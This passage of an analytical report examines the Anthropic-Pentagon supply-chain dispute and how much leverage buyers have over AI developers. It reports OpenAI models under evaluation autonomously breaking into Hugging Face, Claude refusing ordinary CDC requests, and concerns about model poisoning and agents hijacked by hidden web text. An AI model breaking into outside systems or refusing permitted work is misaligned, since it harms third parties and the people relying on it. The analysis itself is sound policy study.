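The D.C. Circuit's refusal in April let the Pentagon keep excluding Claude even after Lin had suspended the other measures. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, quotes the court weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing the military's AI supply during a war. The same summary reports that the Pentagon cancelled its contracts with Anthropic, but the government argued to Lin that the company had not yet lost its federal contracts.

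### Why Anthropic won in California

Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech, which the First Amendment forbids. Anthropic had to show that its public statements were a substantial motive for the three measures, and the government then had to show that it would have taken the same measures without those statements. Michael's own memo helped Anthropic, because he had written in it that the risk rose when the company began behaving "in an increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin also noted that the two limits had been in force for two years, during which the Pentagon gave Anthropic a clearance and identified no supply-chain risk.

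She also found that the government had violated Anthropic's right to due process by giving the company no notice of the evidence and no chance to respond to it beforehand. Anthropic first saw the memo after it had sued.

The designation also failed under the 2010 law. Lin read "sabotage" and "subvert" as covering secret acts such as planting malicious code, not an open argument about contract terms. The law requires the secretary to consider less intrusive measures first. Hegseth had stated that none was available, but Lin found no sign that anyone had looked for one. Pentagon rules also call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote this one while he was negotiating the contract. The government conceded that no law authorised the ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic.

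Anthropic won only in part. Lin rejected its claim that the president had no authority to issue his order, and she repeated that the Pentagon was free to choose a different AI vendor.

### Why it lost in Washington

In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), a D.C. Circuit majority found that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating Claude as a risk (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, and Judge Neomi Rao joined it. The judges noted that Anthropic builds restrictions into the model, and that these had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. Anthropic and the Pentagon had also disputed whether their contract barred Claude from a military operation that was already under way.

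Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Judge Katsas's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail. This could happen even if no one at Anthropic wished the military harm. Katsas and Rao concluded that the president and the secretary of war, not judges, had to weigh this risk against the others.

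They rejected the free-speech claim because they concluded the Pentagon had acted over a contract term it considered essential, not over Anthropic's support for AI regulation. They also found that the company had received prompt notice and a fair chance to contest the decision.

The judges had shown their reasoning at the hearing in May. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that Katsas worried the model was unpredictable and that Rao called it "a fundamental black box". Both descriptions are fair, but they fit any large language model. In California the government had conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than other black-box models, so unpredictability alone can't explain why the Pentagon excluded Claude and kept buying from its competitors.

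Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who had sharply criticised Hegseth's decision at the hearing, disagreed with the majority about what counts as a supply-chain risk and dissented. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse says she argued that Anthropic did meet the 2018 law's definition. This is almost certainly a slip for "did not", because meeting the definition would have been a reason to join the majority. If so, she interpreted the 2018 law much as Lin had interpreted the older one.

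*Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary at key points when Congress had described the threats it had in mind. That complaint is reasonable for a law about supply-chain security, though the phrase "any person" gives the majority some support.

On 13 October Anthropic asked for a rehearing, either by the same three judges or by the full court. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes Anthropic's argument that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of "hostility or bad motive". Anthropic also argued that the ruling conflicts with earlier decisions and that Hegseth had skipped the notice Congress required. It has a recent example to support the argument about notice, because the D.C. Circuit found in August that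 the government should have let a company called Hesai respond before labelling it a "Chinese military company".

The court had not decided on the petition by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case. Morse based this on three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings favouring the executive. Three cases are a small sample, and Anthropic could still lose at a rehearing.

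### Who should decide how the military uses a model?

The Pentagon's argument about accountability is stronger than its argument about sabotage. Elected officials and their appointees answer to the public for military decisions. A supplier that can forbid a lawful operation has some control over those decisions, but its executives don't answer to the public for them.

Michael said in a court declaration that, at a meeting during the negotiations on 4 December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told him the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the limits. Anthropic was offering some flexibility, but a call about defending against incoming missiles could easily last longer than the attack. The limits were also vague enough to cause disputes, since somebody has to decide when surveillance becomes "mass" surveillance.

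Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive, in a conversation with another supplier, had questioned Claude's use in a military operation. Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to that use, and there is no evidence that anyone at Anthropic tried to stop it. Still, a commander could reasonably prefer a supplier who never raises such questions during an operation.

On the other hand, a company can decline to sell something for a particular purpose without commanding an army. The Pentagon knew about the two limits when it signed, Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them, and Hegseth himself said he had other vendors. A supplier that accepts "any lawful use" also has to rely on the customer's own lawyers to determine what is lawful. Michael's argument is a good reason for the Pentagon to reject Anthropic's terms and hire another vendor, but it is no reason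 to stop the Treasury from using Claude for tasks like drafting letters.

### Could Anthropic have interfered with Claude?

Michael's memo warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or "alter the behavior of the model" during a military operation. If true, this would justify excluding almost any supplier. But Anthropic gave evidence that it cannot see, change or shut down the finished model after handing it over, and the government did not rebut this. To update Claude, Anthropic has to train a replacement rather than patch it as Microsoft patches Windows, and the Pentagon and its cloud providers test the replacement before approving it.

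The government's case changed after Anthropic explained this. On 17 March Michael was still warning of a shutdown during an operation. His next declaration, a week later, dealt only with updates, and the government eventually told Lin that real-time access was not its "true concern". It now feared that Anthropic would secretly "poison" a future version.

The new fear is not absurd, since a test can miss behaviour that appears only in a situation nobody thought to try, but it applies equally to any company that replaces Anthropic. The government had also been checking the Claude models it already had for signs of tampering, and did not claim to have found any. If the Pentagon really believed that Anthropic might poison a model, a new contract would not have helped. Lin read one of the government's filings as a concession that accepting its terms would not have spared the company.

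The refusals that concerned the D.C. Circuit are a more realistic problem. In 2025 Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The agency was using the ordinary commercial model, not Claude Gov, and Anthropic and its partners worked with the government to fix the problem. Lin gave the episode little weight because nobody had intended any harm. But even an unintended refusal would be a problem for a soldier with an urgent request.

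The Pentagon can reduce this risk by testing the model on the tasks it will be used for, as the Pentagon already did with Claude Gov. An "any lawful use" term would not reduce the risk by itself, because it changes what the customer may ask for but not how the model was trained.

### Was the designation a punishment?

Much of the evidence for retaliation comes from the government's own words and behaviour, which would be unlikely if officials seriously expected sabotage. In February Hegseth threatened to treat Claude either as too dangerous to use or as too important to do without. Michael called Anthropic a hostile company in one document and was close to a deal with it two days later. In April, White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, the company's new model for cybersecurity. According to news reports cited by Lin, the National Security Agency, which is part of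 the Pentagon, was already deploying it.

The government replied that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years and won contracts throughout, and that it got into trouble only when it rejected a contract term. The D.C. Circuit's judges had taken a similar view in their April order. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reproduces a passage in which they call that refusal the "impetus" for the designation.

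This probably explains what started the dispute, but not how far the government went. A customer who dislikes a supplier's terms usually ends the contract. Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, noted that the Pentagon instead used a rarely invoked statute. The refusal also gave the Pentagon no reason to want the federal housing regulator to drop Claude. Trump's and Hegseth's posts suggest that they wanted to make an example of the company.

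The two courts therefore disagree less than their rulings suggest. Lin considered three measures, including a ban that the government could not defend. The D.C. Circuit reviewed only the narrowest, a designation for which the Pentagon had at least a plausible military motive. The courts do disagree about that designation, because Lin thought the same memo showed retaliation.

### What did other developers accept?

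Hegseth's January order covered every AI contract, so companies that have signed with the Pentagon since then have presumably accepted "any lawful use" in some form. He told Amodei that the other vendors "would never hold any veto power" over the department.

OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. The deal apparently included a "safety layer". In a memo to his staff that day, which soon leaked to the press, Amodei called this "safety theater" and wrote that much of what OpenAI and the Pentagon said about it was "just straight up lies". Amodei was not a neutral judge, because he had just lost the customer to OpenAI, and Lin did not examine whether he was right.

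Anthropic's limits depended on the Pentagon keeping its word, whereas a safety layer, if it is a filter that the developer runs, could block a forbidden request whatever the contract allowed. Such a filter would also give the developer more power to interrupt an operation than Anthropic had, which is the danger Michael described in his memo.

Some OpenAI and Google employees, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit. Neither company filed one in its own name.

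### How did customers react?

Before Lin's injunction, more than 100 corporate customers contacted Anthropic with what it called "deep fear, confusion, and doubt" about being associated with it. Defence contractors began to review their use of Claude, and many looked for ways to stop. One partner with a multi-million-dollar annual contract switched to a competing model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration, a civilian agency.

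Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cut its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients by 50% to 100%, and its total revenue for 2026 by "multiple billions of dollars". Anthropic was suing over these losses, so it had reason to estimate high. The government answered that reports from April and June showed Anthropic's revenue growing. Lin gave this little weight because her injunction was protecting the company by then, so the growth did not show what would have happened without it.

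These customers feared the government, and none of the examples in the ruling suggests that they objected to Anthropic's limits or were unhappy with Claude. A contractor that sells to both the Pentagon and ordinary businesses could lose far more by keeping Claude than by switching to a slightly worse model.

Some of that caution has survived the California ruling. After the D.C. Circuit's decision, lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors to consider whether to give up Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. Although the decision concerns only Claude's place in the Pentagon's information systems, a contractor might find it simpler to ban the model everywhere than to prove that nobody used it on the wrong project. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by the technology trade association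 CCIA, warns that contractors no longer know what might count as a supply-chain risk. CCIA had supported Anthropic in court, but contractors do find it harder to predict a designation if an open disagreement over terms can lead to one.

### How this differs from 2002

John Gilligan of the Air Force pressed Microsoft in 2002, complaining that its product was not good enough. In 2026, Anthropic itself said that Claude was not good enough for one of the uses the military wanted to keep open, and the military wanted to decide that for itself. Amodei knew more about how Claude fails than the Pentagon did, and he volunteered the information, unlike the used-car sellers in Akerlof's model, who withhold what they know about their cars' defects.

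The effects on other people also differ. If Microsoft fixed a flaw for the Air Force, every other Windows customer could benefit, but other Claude customers gain nothing when the Pentagon is free to use Claude for surveillance. The Americans the Pentagon might watch are not parties to the contract.

Gilligan's only threat was to take the Air Force's business elsewhere, and he might not have been able to carry it out. Hegseth's threat to leave was believable because he had other suppliers ready. He then tried to take away Anthropic's other customers too, which is neither exit nor voice in Hirschman's sense. The Pentagon's agreement was worth at most $100 million a year, while Anthropic expected the wider measures to cost it billions, at least 20 times as much.

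Lin's ruling removed most of that extra pressure. But if the September decision stands, the Pentagon can still use a dispute over contract terms to keep a supplier out of other contractors' military work. Gilligan could not have done that to Microsoft, because Congress had not yet passed either law.

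## How much bargaining power do buyers have over AI developers?

A company that dislikes an AI model can usually replace it faster than Microsoft's customers could have replaced Windows in 2001. Its complaints may still have little influence, because most buyers provide a tiny share of the vendor's revenue and the leading developers have been gaining customers very quickly. Many buyers are also in too much of a hurry to wait for better terms. The main exceptions are a few very large customers, the cloud companies that resell the models, and the US government, whose power comes mostly from things other than its spending.

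### Share of the vendor's revenue

StrategyPage's *Information Warfare* (2002), a note on a military news site, called the US government Microsoft's biggest customer and said it bought billions of dollars of software a year, including software that came with new hardware. It gave no source. Microsoft's total revenue was about $28 billion in the year to June 2002, so even $2 billion would have been 7% of it. The Air Force's 2004 contract was worth only about $85 million a year, or roughly 0.2% of Microsoft's revenue by then. John Gilligan's threat to take the Air Force's business elsewhere therefore gave Microsoft reason to worry mainly if other agencies might follow.

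AI developers depend heavily on business customers. About 80% of Anthropic's $16.3 billion in revenue in the first half of 2026 came from enterprise customers who pay according to use, according to the company's S-1, the prospectus a company files before it first sells shares to the public (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). OpenAI began the year with 40% of its revenue from businesses. The Next Web's *OpenAI CFO tells shareholders enterprise revenue has overtaken ChatGPT* reports that this share exceeded 50% months earlier than the company had forecast.

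Businesses negotiate with AI developers separately, though they could demand a great deal if they negotiated together. *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* (McEachran, 2026) notes that two unnamed customers each provided 12% of Anthropic's revenue in 2025. In the first nine months of 2026, no customer provided more than 10%, and the five largest together provided about a quarter. According to *Anthropic*, a profile by the private-company research firm Sacra, 11,900 customers each spent at least $100,000 in the year to September, for a total of $26.1 billion. They spent an average of $2.2 million each, or about 0.006% of Anthropic's revenue. The five largest customers averaged about 5% each, so their complaints probably reach senior executives.

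Amazon and Google may have more influence than any ordinary customer, because about 48% of Anthropic's 2026 sales went through their cloud platforms. Either could refuse to list a model it considered unsafe. But both earn money when Claude sells, and Google also invests in Anthropic and is one of its largest suppliers of computing. They have little reason to reject a popular model over risks their customers haven't complained about.

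### What the Pentagon's business was worth

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows how small even a famous contract can be. The agreement that Anthropic announced in 2025 was worth at most $100 million a year. On 12 February 2026, less than two weeks before Pete Hegseth gave the company his deadline, Anthropic (2026) announced run-rate revenue of $14 billion. A run rate scales up recent sales to a full year. The calculation is

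$100 million ÷ $14 billion = 0.7%

The contract would be 2.2% of the $4.6 billion that Anthropic actually took in during 2025. The run rate is the better comparison because Anthropic was deciding about future sales. On revenue alone, it would have made sense for Anthropic to give up at most $100 million a year to keep the contract.

A ban that spread to other customers could cost much more. The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation* lists the estimates that the company gave a court in March:

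| Revenue at risk | Annual amount | Share of $14 billion |
|---|---|---|
| The Pentagon agreement, at its ceiling | $100 million | 0.7% |
| Existing and expected Defense Department contracts | Over $150 million | Over 1.1% |
| All expected public-sector revenue | Over $500 million | Over 3.6% |
| The whole business, if "multiple billions" means two | $2 billion | 14% |

Some of Anthropic's losses were in civilian business. Talks with financial institutions over deals worth about $180 million ran into trouble, and a financial technology company halved a $10 million contract because of the "situation" with the Pentagon. A partner dropped Claude for its work at the Food and Drug Administration, which cost Anthropic more than $100 million in expected sales. Fortune (2026) quotes Dan Ives, an analyst at the investment firm Wedbush, saying that businesses would "put pencils down" on Anthropic projects.

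Four days before Anthropic filed its lawsuit, its chief executive wrote in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) that the designation left the vast majority of customers unaffected, because it covered only the use of Claude as a direct part of the department's contracts. Anthropic wanted to reassure its customers, but in the lawsuit it also wanted to convince a judge that it was losing them. Both claims could be true, because nervous customers may leave even if the law doesn't require them to.

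Anthropic's revenue rose from $4.7 billion in the first quarter to $11.6 billion in the second, according to Sacra. A $2 billion loss would have been 6% of the revenue it went on to earn in nine months, though the California injunction protected it for most of that time. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that Anthropic still warned in its prospectus in October that customers might delay purchases or ask for extra contractual protection because of the dispute.

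The government also has powers that no other customer has. In June the Commerce Department restricted exports of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company switched them off for every customer to make sure it complied. Cancelling a $100 million contract would not have taken the models off the market. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) says the department later lifted the restrictions.

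### The cost of switching

The trial judge in Microsoft's antitrust case found in 1999 that Windows had at least 95% of the market for operating systems on Intel-compatible personal computers. StrategyPage still thought the Air Force's threat to switch to Linux was real, because many Air Force staff liked Linux and most of the business software they needed ran on it. This was probably too optimistic, since the Air Force later spent two years testing its programs just to change the settings in Windows, and moving them to Linux would have been a much bigger job.

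Customers can leave an AI developer fairly easily. Kahn reports that many of Anthropic's contracts let customers cut their usage or leave with little or no notice. By Sacra's figures, Anthropic's customers had committed to $13.8 billion of future purchases at the end of September, less than the company had sold in the previous three months. Sacra also says that companies often use both OpenAI and Anthropic and move work between them when a new release changes which model is better, although it doesn't estimate how many do so. Spellbook, which sells contract-review software, moved much of its spending to OpenAI after Anthropic released a competing legal product.

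Cloud customers rarely change provider, but they can often change models without changing clouds. Google Cloud, for example, sells both Claude and Google's own Gemini. A customer that switches from Claude to Gemini can leave its data where it is, though it will still have to test the new model and probably rewrite some of its prompts.

The investment-data company PitchBook takes the opposite view of coding tools. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026) argues that customers have built Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, so deeply into their systems for testing and releasing software that they can't simply swap the model. It estimates that a lead on benchmarks has a half-life of six to twelve months, while switching costs last longer. Both accounts are plausible for different products. A program that has a model summarize letters can use almost any model, but an agent with access to a company's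 code needs permissions, security checks and staff who know how it behaves.

Anthropic has also been trying to keep its customers. Kahn reports that it offers lower rates to companies that sign multi-year contracts with a minimum spend and no right to cancel. A buyer that wants better safety terms should ask for them before signing such a contract, because afterwards it can't threaten to leave.

### Credible alternatives

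In 2001 a company could replace Microsoft's web server with Apache, but had no comparable alternative on the desktop. Buyers today can choose among several strong AI models, and the leader changes. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) cites data from Ramp showing that Anthropic passed OpenAI in business customers for the first time in April.

Open-weight models also give buyers more choice. The best of them are only months behind the strongest closed models. Cursor, which makes coding software, built its Composer 2.5 model on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The American company Fireworks offers the newer Kimi K3 on servers in the United States and keeps none of the customer's data, according to Sacra. Matt Rogers, the chief executive of the home-appliance company Mill, told Axios that some open models were as good as the paid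 ones. But PitchBook says open models lack the tools large companies need to connect a model to the rest of their software. This is a bigger obstacle for a hospital or a bank than for a software company like Cursor.

US agencies have fewer vendors to choose from because OMB tells them to favour American AI. They can still try several vendors' models side by side, at no up-front cost, on USAi, a shared platform described in GSA's *AI in Action* (2025). An agency that has already tested a second model on its own work can make a much more convincing threat to leave its current vendor.

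### Buyers in a hurry

Gartner's clients could wait before buying .NET products in 2001 because the software they already had still worked. AI buyers seem much less patient. After her first 90 days as OpenAI's chief revenue officer, Dresser wrote in *The next phase of enterprise AI* that customers had an "immense sense of urgency". Sales executives tend to say this, but the spending supports her claim. Anthropic's net revenue retention was about 900%, against CrowdStrike's 112% in the year of its outage, and a customer increasing its orders ninefold is unlikely to convince a vendor that it will stop buying.

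Customers have pushed back on cost. A consultant told Axios that one client had accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in a month. Anthropic's growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third, and the company estimated that price cuts had reduced its revenue by about $600 million. In the commentary *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) attributes the slowdown mainly to models that compared badly with OpenAI's. He also mentions a possible summer lull and problems with data retention on Fable, the only one of these causes that resembles a safety complaint.

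Buyers would have more power in a slump, because Anthropic has promised to pay for much of its computing whether it uses it or not. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, puts Anthropic's infrastructure contracts at $630 billion and says it can't cancel 70% of that amount. When computing is scarce, these commitments give buyers little power, because Anthropic can sell a departing customer's capacity to someone else. In the third quarter it was still buying about $5 billion of expensive short-term computing. If demand fell, every lost customer would leave Anthropic paying for computing it didn't need.

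### ChatGPT for a dollar

In 2025 several AI companies were competing for the US government's business, and ProPublica reports that agencies could use ChatGPT for $1, Gemini for 47 cents and xAI's Grok for 42 cents. The administration hoped these low prices would help agencies adopt AI. It was also a good time to ask for stronger commitments on testing and data, but GSA's AI clause became mandatory only about a year later.

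An agency that pays a dollar for a product has almost no money to withhold if the product is disappointing. The vendor presumably cares about the agency's recommendation to others and about the renewal, when it can charge a normal price, but by then the agency's staff may depend on the product.

After cyberattacks linked to Russia, China and Iran in the early 2020s, the Biden administration asked technology companies to help protect federal systems. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, pledged $150 million in technical services, and the company offered agencies a free trial of a security upgrade. ProPublica found that agencies were effectively locked in once they had installed the upgrade, because switching to a competitor after the trial would have been difficult and costly. They then had little choice but to pay for a more expensive subscription. A former Microsoft salesperson said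 the plan had succeeded "beyond what any of us could have imagined".

Microsoft replied that its "sole goal during this period" had been to support an urgent request from the administration to protect agencies from foreign hackers. The request was real, and the agencies did need better security. But Microsoft's reply does little to answer the complaint about lock-in, because a company can meet an urgent need and still expect to make money from it later. The government's demand for safety also made it more dependent on the vendor whose products it was worried about.

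A chatbot that staff use only to draft letters is easier to abandon than security software that runs throughout an agency. It becomes harder to abandon once staff have connected it to their files and built agents with it. GSA warns that usage costs can grow quickly and advises agencies to set limits. An agency could also agree on the renewal price at the start and keep a second model in regular use so that it can still switch.

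### Does competition help the buyer?

Competition among developers gives buyers bargaining power because a threat to leave is believable only if the buyer has other suppliers, as the Pentagon did when it made its threat. Competition can also reward restraint. After OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT, Anthropic ran a Super Bowl campaign promising that Claude would stay free of them. But while any customer can see whether a product shows advertisements, very few can tell whether its developer spent an extra month looking for dangerous behaviour.

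Developers have a strong reason to compete on speed. If a new model would lead the market for six months before a competitor overtook it, delaying its launch by two months for more safety work would cut that lead by a third, assuming the competitor kept to its schedule. Microsoft stopped work on Windows for about two months in 2002, partly because few of its customers could leave. Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic's prospectus to mean that the company won't slow down unless the whole industry does, and that it will lose to its rivals unless AI speeds up its own research. If that interpretation is right, customers who always move to the newest model add to the pressure to release quickly.

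Customers who want fewer safeguards can also threaten to leave. Anthropic estimated that customers who broke its usage policy or commercial terms contributed 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, Sacra reports. On revenue of $33.2 billion, that is between $1.7 billion and $2.3 billion, many times the value of the Pentagon agreement. Not all of these customers were doing something dangerous, since a customer could break the commercial terms just by reselling access. But a developer that enforces its rules strictly loses substantial revenue, and some of the customers it removes will go to a competitor.

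Developers do sometimes accept such losses. In its February statement on the Pentagon dispute, Anthropic said that it had given up several hundred million dollars by cutting off companies linked to the Chinese Communist Party. A fast-growing company can afford this more easily than most, and can also more easily do without a buyer that asks for too much. Tully reports that Anthropic had 950 customers spending over $100,000 a year in September 2025 and 11,900 a year later. That is a net gain of about 30 a day, enough on average to replace a customer that left over a safety clause within an hour, although some of the gain came from existing customers whose spending had grown.

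OpenAI is in a weaker position. EconoTimes' *OpenAI's Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) reports that OpenAI's annualised revenue had not grown for two months and that its quarterly performance was nearly 20% below its projections. It can't rely on new business to replace customers it drives away, so a large company negotiating with OpenAI at the end of 2026 has a better chance of getting the terms it wants than it would have had in the summer.

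## Which AI risks do buyers have reason to reduce?

OpenAI's weak sales may help a large customer get better terms, but the customer still has to decide what to ask for. Buyers have good reason to press AI developers about leaked data, outages and false answers, because they bear much of the loss. The same is partly true of agents that a stranger can hijack. Buyers have much less reason to use their bargaining power on what a developer's other customers do, on its internal systems, or on disasters that would mostly hurt the public. So far their contracts do little about any of these. Outsiders tested the monitoring of OpenAI's internal agents in 2026, but no customer is known to have asked for the test.

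### Seven risks

The last column of this table covers only what buyers can use, so it leaves out laws.

| Risk | Who bears the loss | Can a buyer check? | Does a contract, certificate or memo address it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data leaks | The buyer and the people the data describes | Partly, through audit reports | Yes: data terms, SOC 2, FedRAMP, GSA's clause |
| Outages | The buyer | Yes, once they happen | Partly: FedRAMP covers backups and recovery |
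| False answers | The buyer and anyone who relies on the answer | Yes, by testing its own questions | Weakly: GSA's clause asks for reasonable efforts |
| Hijacking of agents by hostile text | The buyer first, then its contacts | Partly, by attacking its own agent | Weakly: agencies may test, and AIUC-1 is optional |
| Misuse by other customers | The victims | Barely: it can try harmful requests but can't see other users | Little: agencies request usage policies and system cards |
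| Misbehaviour inside the developer's systems | The developer and outsiders | No | Almost nothing: FedRAMP limits access and requires logs |
| Large-scale harm to the public | Everyone | No | Little: system cards describe tests, and ISO/IEC 42001 requires a process |

Contracts and certificates mostly offer weaker protection against a risk when the buyer bears less of the loss. False answers are an exception, because OpenAI and Anthropic don't guarantee accuracy even though a company pays for the mistake when its chatbot misleads customers. The company can also test the chatbot fairly cheaply. Buyers get results most easily when the vendor already knows how to fix the problem, as with encryption.

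GAO showed in November 2026 that a buyer can test for misuse to some extent. According to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026), all four chatbots provided information that GAO said could help someone carry out a terrorist attack. A bank with a good testing team could try something similar. But a bank that required a chatbot to pass such a test could not have bought any of the four, and its own staff were unlikely to ask for such information anyway.

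These levers also don't affect products that never go through purchasing. Nari Johnson and colleagues interviewed employees of seven US cities for *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (2025) and found that cities often acquired AI without a conventional procurement process, which made it harder to oversee. Interviews in seven cities can't show how common this is nationally, but GAO's review of federal AI purchases found something similar.

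### Why buyers underpay

Suppose a safety measure costs a developer $50 million a year and prevents $200 million of expected harm. It is clearly worth taking, but the developer's customers gain only from the share of the harm that would have fallen on them. If C is the cost, H the harm prevented and s the customers' share, then as a group they would pay for the measure only when

C < s × H

If the measure makes agents harder to hijack, the customers' share of the $200 million in prevented harm might be 40%. They would gain $80 million, more than enough to cover the cost. If it stops fraudsters from using the model, the customers' share might be 5%, or $10 million, which is less than the cost, so they would rather do without it. The other $190 million of harm would fall on people who have no contract with the developer.

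But customers don't negotiate as a group. With 10,000 equal customers, each would gain $8,000 from the first measure and $1,000 from the second. A customer pays only for its own complaint, not for the measure, but $8,000 buys about two days of an expensive lawyer's time. A customer that provides 5% of the revenue, as Anthropic's five largest do on average, might gain $4 million from the first measure and $500,000 from the second. The largest customers therefore have some reason to complain even about fraud, if they can tell which model the fraudster used.

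Customers are also members of the public, so they would bear some of the harm from a large disaster. But a purchasing manager gets no credit for slightly reducing the chance of one, and threatening to leave a vendor is useless after the disaster has happened.

An incident in July 2026 fits this argument. While OpenAI was evaluating two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, the models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *5 Things To Know On OpenAI Hugging Face Autonomous Hack* (Alspach, 2026) reports that the models did this on their own. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, believed that OpenAI had meant no harm. The victim was an outside company, and OpenAI's customers had no obvious loss. Their contracts cover the products they use, and at least one of these models was not yet a product.

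Security professionals told Tredger (2026), in *Hugging Face incident charged up interest in agentic AI, say pros*, that the Hugging Face attack had changed how businesses talk about agents but had not made them less enthusiastic. Some of these professionals work for companies that sell security products, so their answers are no substitute for a survey of buyers. Federal agencies did not wait long after the attack, since OpenAI made its GPT-5.6 models available to them within weeks. OpenAI's revenue stopped growing in the autumn, but no evidence connects this to the attack, and Anthropic's growth had slowed too.

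### Could one buyer's demands protect everyone?

The best reply to the externality argument is that customers have selfish reasons to want agents that do only what they are told. If an agent with a company's credit card obeys text hidden on a web page, or gets around a restriction to finish its task, the company is usually the first to suffer. Khetan Gajjar, a technology executive at the security firm Mimecast, told Tredger that agents without hard limits will "simply keep going until they hit a technical or commercial wall". He was warning businesses about their own agents, but his description would also fit the models that broke into Hugging Face. If the same tendency causes both problems, a bank protecting its own accounts has reason to demand a model that is also safer inside OpenAI.

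The benefit could also spread more easily than it did from the Air Force's contract with Microsoft, where other customers had to apply the secure settings themselves. An AI developer usually serves the same model to many customers, so if one bank gets it to train the model to resist hidden instructions, the other customers get the improvement without asking. This weakens the free-rider problem, because only one or two customers need to demand the improvement, provided they are large enough to influence the developer.

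But a buyer can often protect itself more easily by restricting what its agent can access. Blocking the agent from the payroll system, for example, limits the damage if the agent is hijacked but doesn't protect anyone else. OpenAI's terms encourage this by making customers responsible for the access they give an agent. A large buyer can also get its own version of a product, as the Pentagon did with Claude Gov, and any safeguards it secures may apply only to that version.

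Making agents more obedient doesn't reduce misuse, because a fraudster also wants an agent that follows instructions, ignores distractions and finishes the job. A developer that improved its agents only as far as paying customers demanded could make them much harder to hijack but also slightly more useful to criminals. The reply is strong for hijacked agents and fairly good for misbehaviour inside the developer, but it doesn't apply to misuse by other customers.

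### Why did buyers act in 2001?

Code Red and Nimda also harmed outsiders. If buyers ignore harm to others, it may seem odd that companies complained to Microsoft at all.

Software customers complained about worms because the worms hurt them too, and a patch that protected a company also protected the outsiders its server would have attacked. A hijacked AI agent can likewise harm both the customer using it and other people. But when a developer also rents its model to a fraudster, its other customers have even less reason to act than the owners of the webcams used in the attack on Dyn, because nothing those customers own takes part in the fraud.

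The worms were also easy to notice and to blame on a product. Two struck within ten weeks, and it was public knowledge that both attacked Microsoft's web server. By contrast, someone who receives a fraudulent letter written by AI rarely knows which model wrote it. Misbehaviour inside an AI developer may never become public, and a large disaster may happen without smaller ones first to warn buyers.

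Even with all these advantages, buyers' complaints in 2001 probably worked in large part because of Microsoft's plans for .NET. A developer whose customers have suffered no loss will face much less pressure from them.

### Did Grok's offensive answers affect federal purchasing?

A government might act on behalf of outsiders even when a company would not. An opportunity came in July 2025, when Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, gave antisemitic answers and praised Adolf Hitler. The failure was public, so agencies could see it without a special test.

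Within days of Grok's offensive answers, xAI announced an agreement worth up to $200 million with the Pentagon, according to CBS News' *Pentagon to start using Grok as part of a $200 million contract*. xAI also said its products would be available through GSA. The Pentagon told Fortune (2025) that it was "excited to work" with xAI and the other companies it had given contracts. GSA said it welcomed all American companies and models "who abide by our terms and conditions". The Pentagon had probably negotiated its agreement before the offensive answers, but it had time to postpone the announcement.

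GSA seems to have reacted more strongly in private. It had apparently planned a discount deal with xAI like the ones it made with OpenAI and Anthropic. FedScoop cites a Wired report, based on anonymous sources, that the plan fell through after the antisemitic answers. By August, the government reseller Carahsoft no longer listed xAI's federal contract on its website.

The interruption ended less than three months after Grok praised Hitler. On 25 September 2025, GSA (2025) announced that each agency could buy the chatbot for 42 cents, GSA's lowest price for an AI model so far. FedScoop reported that the offer would last 18 months, the longest term of any such deal.

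GSA may have gained a safety review from the delay. According to Particle News, a news aggregator, GSA's AI safety team reviewed Grok 3 and Grok 4, found Grok 4 suitable and planned to keep monitoring it. Several Democratic lawmakers and advocacy groups still objected. A review is a reasonable response, but there is no public evidence that GSA made xAI change the model before signing. Even if Grok improved, that would not prove that pressure from buyers had worked, because the publicity alone gave xAI enough reason to fix it.

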